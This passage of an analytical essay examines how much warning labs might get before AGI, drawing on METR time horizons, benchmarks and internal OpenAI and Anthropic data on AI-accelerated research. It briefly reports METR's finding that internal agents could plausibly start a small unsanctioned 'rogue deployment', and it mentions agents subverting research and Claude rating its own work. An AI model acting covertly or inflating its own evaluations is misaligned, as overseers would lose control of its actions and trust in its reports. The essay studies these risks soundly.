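Uncertainty about the starting point also matters. The range for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, the uncertainty in that one measurement could change the warning time by 15 months.

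### Running the test backwards

A forecast of this kind made in March 2023 would have been too low. GPT-4's time horizon was then 3.5 minutes, and doubling it every seven months gives about two hours by March 2026. METR's estimate for that month was at least 16 hours, which implies an actual doubling time of about 4.4 months or less.

An eightfold error is only three doublings, but at seven months per doubling it amounts to 21 months. The seven-month trend would have put a 16-hour horizon in December 2027 instead of March 2026. A lab that planned to act three years before the forecast date would have started in December 2024, 15 months before the horizon was reached.

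Nobody could have made this forecast in 2023, because METR first published the series in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The seven-month rate also comes from data up to 2025, and the forecast is wrong even with that advantage. GPT-4's figure predates METR's correction and depends on the task suite. METR's older tasks gave GPT-4 a horizon of 5.4 minutes, which leads to a forecast of 3.2 hours, still too low by a factor of five.

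A forecaster could have started from the 2025 paper, which already mentioned that progress might have sped up since 2024. Extending Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon from February 2025 to March 2026 gives 3.6 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months and 9.5 hours if it doubles every four. Both estimates were too low, but the one that assumed faster progress was much closer. Second Thoughts interpreted the same paper as evidence against the most aggressive AGI forecasts, which was reasonable if the long-run rate held.

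This is one test, and it covers a period when progress sped up. If the commentary on reinforcement learning is right and growth slows, someone who extends the 89-day trend from 2026 will make the opposite mistake and expect AGI too soon.

### Whether the tasks resemble work

The arithmetic so far relies on the generous assumption that the horizon measures general ability. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the horizon is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR scores its tasks automatically, which leaves out most work that calls for value judgments. None of the tasks involves cooperating or competing with anyone else, and a mistake is penalized in very few of them. Witkin also objects that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample.

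His objection to METR's human times matters less for the forecast than his objection about realism. If the times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would halve and the target would be one doubling further away. That would add four to seven months at the slower two rates, without changing the slope. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hired lacked an employee's background. On realism, if messy work gets harder for AI faster than its length increases, the line for real jobs could be flatter than METR's, and extending METR's line would give a date that is too early by an unknown amount.

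METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of tasks, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential growth, but from very different levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some essential kind of work is a hundredth of its horizon in software, and both double every four months, that work reaches the one-year target 27 months after software does. AGI has to cover most cognitive work, so its date depends on the slow areas. AI research is closer to software, so this lag gives less extra time to a lab that cares mainly about automated research.

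Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that AI performance on real tasks lags far behind benchmark results, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, public trend lines exaggerate how near AGI is. A lab whose own records showed this would be justified in discounting the trend lines, but the same argument would give a convenient excuse to any lab that wanted to carry on regardless.

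### Benchmarks run out

The more familiar way to follow AI is through scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Benchmarks are poorly suited to tracking long-term progress because they saturate, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

Scores on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, rose faster than that. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026. Within months, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on a revised version of that tier. The revision makes the two scores less comparable, but it can't plausibly explain most of the difference. Epoch declared the tier saturated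 in September.

A lab watching for AGI from three years away would therefore have to change tests at least once before AGI arrived. Second Thoughts points out that nobody can forecast future models' scores on tests hard enough for them, because those tests don't exist yet. Performance on one test is also a weak guide to performance on another. Somebody in 2013 could have projected progress in speech recognition two years ahead, but could not have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. A high score can also mean little in practice. By 2018, language models beat people on a reading comprehension test but were useless for most tasks.

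Epoch tries to get around benchmark saturation with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. When an old test saturates, newer and harder ones can extend the trend line, as long as some models have taken both. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra first on the index with 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the frontier rose about 15 points in the following year.

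At 15 points a year, the index three years before AGI will be about 45 points below its level when AGI arrives. Nobody knows what that level will be, because no score on the index marks the point at which a model can do a person's job. METR's scale at least has units that people can argue about. The index is better for detecting a change in the rate of progress. If the frontier began to gain 30 points a year, everyone could see it without agreeing on what score corresponds to AGI.

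A single overall score also does not show differences between skills. Astra, which leads the overall index, scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167. A lab that expects AI research to be automated first should care more about the software score.

### What scaling laws can forecast

Labs have a more dependable trend than any of these, but it forecasts something less useful. A scaling law relates the resources that go into training a model to its training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. A simple version is

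L = E + A / C^α,

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computing, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes, because text is never fully predictable. If α were 0.05, for illustration, ten times as much computing would remove about 11% of the avoidable loss.

Sarma and colleagues count this regularity among the useful inputs for forecasting, along with trends in computing and investment. A lab that knows which data centres it will have in three years can estimate reasonably well the loss it could reach by training in the same way.

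But the loss is an average over a huge amount of text, and the formula doesn't predict which abilities come with a lower average. If a task requires getting ten steps right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. A modest, steady improvement on the steps therefore looks like a leap on the whole task. Someone who measured the steps could have predicted the leap, but only if they knew in advance which steps mattered, and nobody knows that for proving a theorem or choosing a research direction.

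Scaling laws of this kind also describe only training on text. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from the reinforcement learning that follows, which a forecast of training loss does not cover. So a lab can know roughly how much computing power it will have in three years without knowing what its models will be able to do.

### Published lists of signs

No single trend line is good enough, so several people have published lists of things to watch. One of the more testable is *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay written around the start of 2025. It describes a fast path and a slow path to AGI, which it defines as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. Even on the fast path, it describes AGI before the end of 2028 as hard to imagine without several lucky breakthroughs.

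On the essay's fast path, there would be major progress on many signs in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. The signs included superhuman scores on very difficult tests, agents that work coherently for hours, continued geometric growth in data-centre spending, and at least one fundamental breakthrough a year. Reasoning models would also have to get good at tasks without clear right answers.

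Two years later, the results are mixed. The FrontierMath scores and METR's horizons fit the fast path. The evaluation-design test in METR's November update fits it poorly, because the models' work was borderline at best on a task without a clear right answer. According to the essay, slow and unreliable progress on several signs would be strong evidence against AGI being close, but if AI fell short in only one or two respects, its superhuman strengths elsewhere might make up for them. Weak judgment alone therefore doesn't rule out the fast path.

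In its slow path, AI doubles the speed at which people search for new ideas, yet AGI still hasn't arrived by 2035. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one. The two measures aren't identical, but a doubling of speed is evidently possible whether or not AGI is near.

Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to set explicit triggers for rethinking their plans. Their two suggested triggers are AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own and AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research. They would also track time horizons, scores on privately held tests and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them, and update far more often than once a year.

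If "several weeks" means three, the trigger about software projects corresponds to 120 hours on METR's scale. A one-year task is then only about four more doublings away, which would take 28 months at the seven-month rate, 16 at the four-month rate and 12 at the 89-day rate. Under the one-year definition of AGI, the trigger would therefore give less than three years' warning at any of these rates. It is better suited to its stated purpose of prompting people who expect AGI much later to reconsider. A lab that wanted three years' warning would have to set its trigger at a level that looks unremarkable, such as four hours, and accept a high risk of false alarms.

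Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks benchmarks alone can't justify sounding the alarm. *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton's summary of her interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, reports that she considers observed productivity the ultimate measure, above all inside the AI companies. She would rather know what fraction of pull requests (proposed changes to a company's code) AI both writes and reviews than what share of the code AI writes, the figure executives like to cite. If AI writes nearly all the code but people still check every line, people still limit the pace. That limit starts to disappear when AI does both jobs. Cotra would also watch how much higher-level decision-making the companies hand over to AI.

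Cotra also wants more randomised trials in which some developers use AI and others don't. METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down. A later trial suggested a speedup, but problems with its method limit confidence in the result. Cotra sees the conflicting results as a reason to run larger trials, including some run by companies when they introduce new tools to their own staff.

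Cotra's most practical proposal is that companies publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. Companies now usually publish scores when they release a model, so the public may know nothing about a much better one in use internally. With a four-month doubling time, a quarterly report would leave outsiders less than one doubling behind. If a company kept a model to itself for a year, outsiders would be three doublings behind, a gap the same size as the error in the backward test from 2023.

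Companies may be reluctant to share this information. Cotra considered having a third party publish an anonymous industry average, but there are so few frontier labs that people could guess which lab was which. She is also sceptical of confidential reports to a government agency, because a small office with too few technical staff might misread the evidence or fail to convince anyone else. She prefers publication, since researchers are still working out which signs matter. Current practice is far from that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

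## What labs measure about AI doing their own research

Outsiders can test a model only after a lab releases it, so only the lab knows how well its unreleased models do its own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post from June 2026, argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. One example is CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. They can evidently reproduce finished research, but their scores don't show whether a lab is making discoveries faster.

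OpenAI and Anthropic both published internal measurements in 2026. Such measurements could give a lab years of extra warning before AGI, or only months.

### How often agents finish the job

OpenAI's researchers work with coding agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors. In its September report, OpenAI estimated how often these agents succeed. It used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of researchers' tasks, and sorted the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The task lengths are estimates, whereas METR times people on most of its tasks.

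Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI followed this with a longer study on 18 November, using an updated method. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success varied widely by type of work, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

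| Type of work | Tasks the agents completed |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

METR's curve can be used to convert the overall figures roughly into time horizons. If every two-to-four-hour task takes three hours and every four-to-eight-hour task takes six, the curve through OpenAI's figures gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. That is a doubling time of five months, close to the recent pace on METR's own tasks, though the horizons are much shorter.

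The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. Agents got much better at long tasks without getting much more reliable at short ones. Both figures come from extending the curves well below the shortest tasks used to fit them, but Naam gets a similar figure with a different method. After adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools, he estimates OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes and Google's at nine, the latter from data that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model.

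Naam calculates that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling and 35 months at seven. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than in extrapolations of METR's chart. If so, it isn't catching up with the estimates at all. Two executives with the same internal data could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one looked at the 50% horizon and the other at the 80% horizon. The 80% horizon is probably more relevant to letting AI do research unsupervised, and the 50% horizon to how much help researchers are getting.

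OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. In an invented example, agents always complete 75% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. If easy tasks rise from 13% to 52% of what researchers delegate, the overall success rate goes from 23% to 46% with no improvement in the agents. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of the problem, because a three-hour monitoring job is much easier for an agent than three hours of systems coding. The bias can also go the other way. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were giving agents more high-level work, which would hide some of the improvement. A lab could separate improvement in the agents from changes in delegation by running each new model on the same sample of old tasks.

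### More agents, mostly human ideas

The use of agents grew much faster than their success rate. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, at OpenAI's customer prices. For the same measure, iXBT reports $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers reached about $23,000 a day. In October, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days per researcher per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May.

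An agent can spend eight hours on an approach that fails, so running time doesn't measure useful work. But there are other signs that agents have replaced some human help. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where colleagues could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power, so agents don't explain the whole increase.

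Agents have contributed much less to deciding what to try. In September, OpenAI sorted agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. In November, it asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, Infobae reports, researchers in pre-training (the first, largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

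Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for both models. They were relying on memory and may prefer to think the ideas were theirs, so I would not put much weight on the exact division. The change within pre-training is more interesting because pre-training researchers gave a different answer about a model released only about two months later. One researcher OpenAI interviewed had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Others complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that someone has to check before OpenAI runs it on a larger scale.

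### Anthropic's index and METR's investigation

Anthropic measures something closer to control of the research. In September 2026 it published an index of how much of its AI research Claude, its family of models, "leads" under human supervision. The share was under 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which makes it practical to rate a lot of it, but Claude was in effect rating its own work. If newer versions of Claude give the same work higher ratings, the index could rise without any change in the research.

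An index like this is also a poor early signal, because it stays near zero until AI is already taking over the research. In February it would have given executives almost nothing to act on. If the odds of Claude leading a piece of work kept rising as fast as they did over those six months, the share of work it leads would pass 90% by February 2027. The rise may well slow, since the remaining work is probably harder, but even a much slower rise would leave far less than three years between the first visible change in the index and Claude leading most of the research.

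Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR then investigated this and published its conclusions on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes the investigation, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR unusually good access, including data on training, computing power and the test results of unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

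METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that number very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause.

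METR's figure may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI improves fastest on those. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it isn't confident of that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

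Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted evidence that it said could help other developers go faster. METR, which saw the redacted evidence, said that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

METR also examined the company's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' findings. She thought Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. People who have seen much of the same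 data therefore disagree about whether Anthropic has already crossed these thresholds.

### Asking the staff

The easiest way for a lab to measure AI's effect on research is to ask its researchers. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and judged that the survey provided little evidence either way, because too few people had answered and the response options were too coarse. METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR had found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

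METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested this and there were no public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a key field. It probably would have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. By November, that criticism seemed right. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant, yet METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled.

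Later survey results depend heavily on the question asked. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

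OpenAI took a less direct approach and asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's members, or 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents is as productive as the whole team without them, the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. That is far below 12, though that figure comes from a different company and OpenAI's trade was hypothetical. Still, it is harder to give an extreme answer when the question involves a trade.

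In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. The result doesn't show how strong that preference was.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, helps explain how individuals can feel 12 times faster in a company that is only twice as fast. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by

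1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If half the work goes 12 times faster, the whole goes about 1.8 times faster. Even if that half took no time, the whole would go only twice as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people's capacity to review code became the constraint as Claude wrote more of it. The limit rises quickly as the slow part of the job shrinks, which is why Cotra watches for AI that reviews code as well as writing it.

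### Does the loop sustain itself?

The loop sustains itself only if *r*, the returns to research effort, is at least 1, so that progress keeps its pace without extra staff or chips. A doubling of the pace doesn't establish that, because a useful new tool might speed researchers up once and then bring no further gains. A lab would need to see the pace keep rising after accounting for everything else it had added.

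Successive estimates for Anthropic rose from at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, and then to 1.9 in METR's estimate. But all three fall within METR's confidence interval, and METR attributes the last increase to the use of newer, unreleased models.

Naam argues that the evidence for a powerful loop is weak. He accepts that Anthropic sped up, but says that much of the speedup came from catching up with the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but leave open how much came from AI. METR's finding about computing power does not fully rule out this explanation, because it excludes only faster growth in the computing used for training, and a lab can also spend more on experiments, staff and running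 agents.

OpenAI's results suggest a weaker effect than Anthropic's. OpenAI's frontier has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch index, according to iXBT. Epoch's estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher and covers a period when the use of agents multiplied. However, most of the growth in agent use came after May, and a model reflects research done months before its release. If agents are having a large effect, it should show up in the index during 2027.

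There is also some doubt about whether agents can do the parts of research that now slow people down. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but tested them on poor or artificial data and then abandoned them. They stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, and when criticised they added caveats instead of changing what they were doing. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work they were judging and may have preferred their own approach. But the failures match the complaints about taste from OpenAI's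 staff.

AI can speed up research without having good ideas, though. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI codes well enough for some of the strongest engineers he has met to hand over almost all their coding. Amodei was describing what the systems can do, not explaining the pace of progress. But if coding used to be a large share of the work, Amdahl's law implies that automating it could speed up research substantially even if nothing else got faster.

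Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three scenarios, according to The Decoder. In the first, the trend stalls, for example because energy or chips run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. In the second, which Anthropic believes it is on course for, people keep control of the direction while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. The third is full recursive self-improvement. A lab could move from the second scenario to the third without any single result marking the change. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

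I think the evidence supports a real speedup from AI at Anthropic and probably a smaller one at OpenAI, but it doesn't yet show whether either speedup can sustain itself. The next year of internal data would be much more informative than the last if the labs separated AI's contribution from that of money and staff.

### What else a lab could count

In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 metrics to improve measurement of automation. They recommend using the metrics together, since none tracks automation perfectly. Some concern how far automation has gone, such as how researchers divide their time, how many researchers a lab employs, how it distributes its computing power, and what share of its research spending goes on capital instead of labour. If a lab's output grows while its spending shifts from salaries to computing, AI is probably doing more of the work. A lab can also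 run randomised trials that compare people with and without AI, but these take much more effort.

Other metrics concern oversight, or people's ability to understand the research and correct it. The paper defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. To track this gap, a lab could record how often it uses AI in high-stakes decisions, what it permits its agents to do, and how often they try to subvert the research process. It could also recheck past work to count the AI errors that human reviewers missed. The paper suggests that companies measure progress in safety and capabilities separately, because a single number for "research acceleration" would be just as high if all the gains went to capabilities.

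OpenAI's November study covers the cost of agents relative to human labour and how researchers spend their time, which are among the easier things to measure. It has no section on oversight, which limits its use as a warning, since a lab may need to know when it is losing track of its own research as well as how fast that research is going.

Most of these metrics describe automation that has already happened. The paper calls tests of whether AI could do research leading indicators because they can give earlier notice, but like other benchmarks, they are weak predictors of real work. A lab that wanted three years' notice would still have to extrapolate from its internal data, much as outsiders extrapolate from METR's chart. Its data would be better but would cover a shorter period, since OpenAI's published series on task success begins only in January 2026.

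### How far ahead the labs can see

Labs also see more capable models before the public does. OpenAI was already running experiments with Astra-class models on 20 July 2026, over six weeks before it began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. Anthropic finished training a model that METR calls Model 2 in July, according to The Indian Express, and had not released it when METR's investigation ended in late October. It completed two more, Model 3 and Model 4, in the meantime. These cases suggest a lead of between six weeks and a few months for finished models, and Model 2's lead was still growing. At a four-month doubling time, a lead of that length is about one doubling or less.

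A research result can give much earlier notice. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that a project called RLSlow produced results in mid-2023 that made his team confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in a chain of thought before answering. He describes spending that night at the office with a colleague, trying to absorb the idea that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetimes and wondering how to alert people. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so insiders had roughly 15 months' notice.

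This is probably the best documented example of people at a lab seeing something important long before the public did. But it is a recollection written three years later about a project that succeeded, and labs must have many exciting results that never amount to anything. "In our lifetime" is also a much weaker belief than "within three years". Fifteen months would be a large part of a three-year warning if decision-makers could tell at the time which result mattered.

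Outside access can reduce the labs' advantage. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR's summary of the findings, *Progress Report* (2026), reports that agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were much weaker when the work called for strategic judgement. METR also concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

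METR presents this as a template for assessing companies at regular intervals, rather than each model when it goes on sale. Regular access would help most during the long periods when a lab uses a model privately. But it depends on the companies' cooperation, and the redactions in November show that a lab can admit an investigator and still keep much of the evidence from the public.

The more important advantage may be knowing how fast AI is progressing. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster thezvi quotes, observes that the acceleration is visible only when the internal models are included. Someone who saw only the released models could reasonably argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

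A few months' lead in models moves a forecast by a few months, but a change in the pace of progress can move it by years. Suppose that in October 2025 AGI was six years away at the old pace, and that the pace then permanently doubled. AGI would arrive in October 2028, but anyone still assuming the old pace would expect it in October 2031. A lab that recognised the change immediately would have had three years' warning. METR reached its estimate in the autumn of 2026, after eleven weeks of work with internal data, when only two of those years would have been left.

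## How well people close to a technology have foreseen it

Measurements help a lab only if someone interprets them correctly, and experts have sometimes been badly wrong about their own fields. The most often cited examples are nuclear fission and powered flight.

### Fission and flight

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times*. Soon afterwards Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might run, as Richard Rhodes recounts in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). He patented the idea and gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but he couldn't find an element that would work. In December 1938 he told the Admiralty that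 it might as well drop the patent, the same month that chemists in Berlin found the first evidence that uranium atoms split.

Enrico Fermi was also doubtful. Szilard recalls in his published reminiscences that early in 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". When the physicist Isidor Rabi pressed him, Fermi said this meant about 10%, and Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means they may die of it. Fermi ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942, less than four years later. This one case doesn't show that his estimate was bad, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

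In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, according to a speech Wilbur gave to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908. The brothers had just had a disappointing season with gliders, whose wings gave far less lift than the published tables predicted. They then built a wind tunnel, measured lift for themselves and found better wings. They flew in December 1903. Wilbur was recalling a private remark seven years later, at a dinner in his honour, so he may have exaggerated the number.

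Rutherford and Wright both based their forecasts on the methods they knew. Rutherford was right about the limits of his method, firing particles at atoms one at a time, but wrong to judge the future by it. The people who know today's AI methods best could easily make the same mistake, because they also know the most about why those methods fall short.

But people retell these stories because they are surprising. Other insiders were much too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Homi Bhabha, who presided over the United Nations' 1955 conference on atomic energy, expected controlled fusion within two decades. Seventy years later, no fusion plant supplies an electricity grid.

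AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made a less selective count in the study of discontinuities that DeepMind cites for its assumption of continuity. The researchers examined dozens of historical trends, such as ship size, bridge length and the speed of transatlantic messages. They found ten sudden jumps that each equalled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. Even this count probably overstates how common jumps are, because the researchers asked people to suggest likely examples.

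Nuclear weapons are among the ten because they released so much more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. But they did not surprise the people who built them. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in March 1940 that a bomb was feasible, five years before the first test. An AI lab could likewise foresee a jump that would look sudden on any public chart. However, insiders had that kind of notice of the bomb only after fission was discovered in December 1938, and a year before the discovery even Szilard had little to go on.

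### Three years ahead of a gold medal

Forecasts about AI are easier to score than casual remarks. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. It brought together experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting short-term events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 169 people took part and scores their forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known.

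One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, almost exactly three years after the forecasting tournament. The table shows the probability each group gave to that outcome and to the scores that language models achieved on three benchmarks.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
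|---|---|---|
| Gold-level performance at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts gave the four actual outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but still gave each less than a 50% chance. All four results came from a general improvement in language models, so anyone who underestimated that improvement would tend to get all four wrong.

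Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, one-sixtieth of what the median expert expected. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

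Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the typical participant did no better than a simple extrapolation of the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was no evidence that even the median beat extrapolation. A lab might therefore do at least as well by extrapolating the trend in METR's chart as by asking a panel of advisers, although many of the questions concerned slow-moving trends, which favour extrapolation. Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk, so a lab could not use short-run scores to decide whom to trust about the long run.

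### Experts who revise slowly

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, LEAP, has made the same mistake about AI over much shorter periods. Late in 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Five years of expected progress had apparently happened within weeks, but the hard section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving five. Earlier models had already solved three between them, though none had solved more than one.

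A later survey opened on 20 April 2026 and asked about METR's 80% time horizon. The best model's horizon was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. LEAP reports that the median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Eight hours is only about 1.4 doublings from Mythos's level, which would take under six months if the horizon doubles every four months and about ten months if it doubles every seven. The experts' date makes sense only if they expected progress to slow abruptly.

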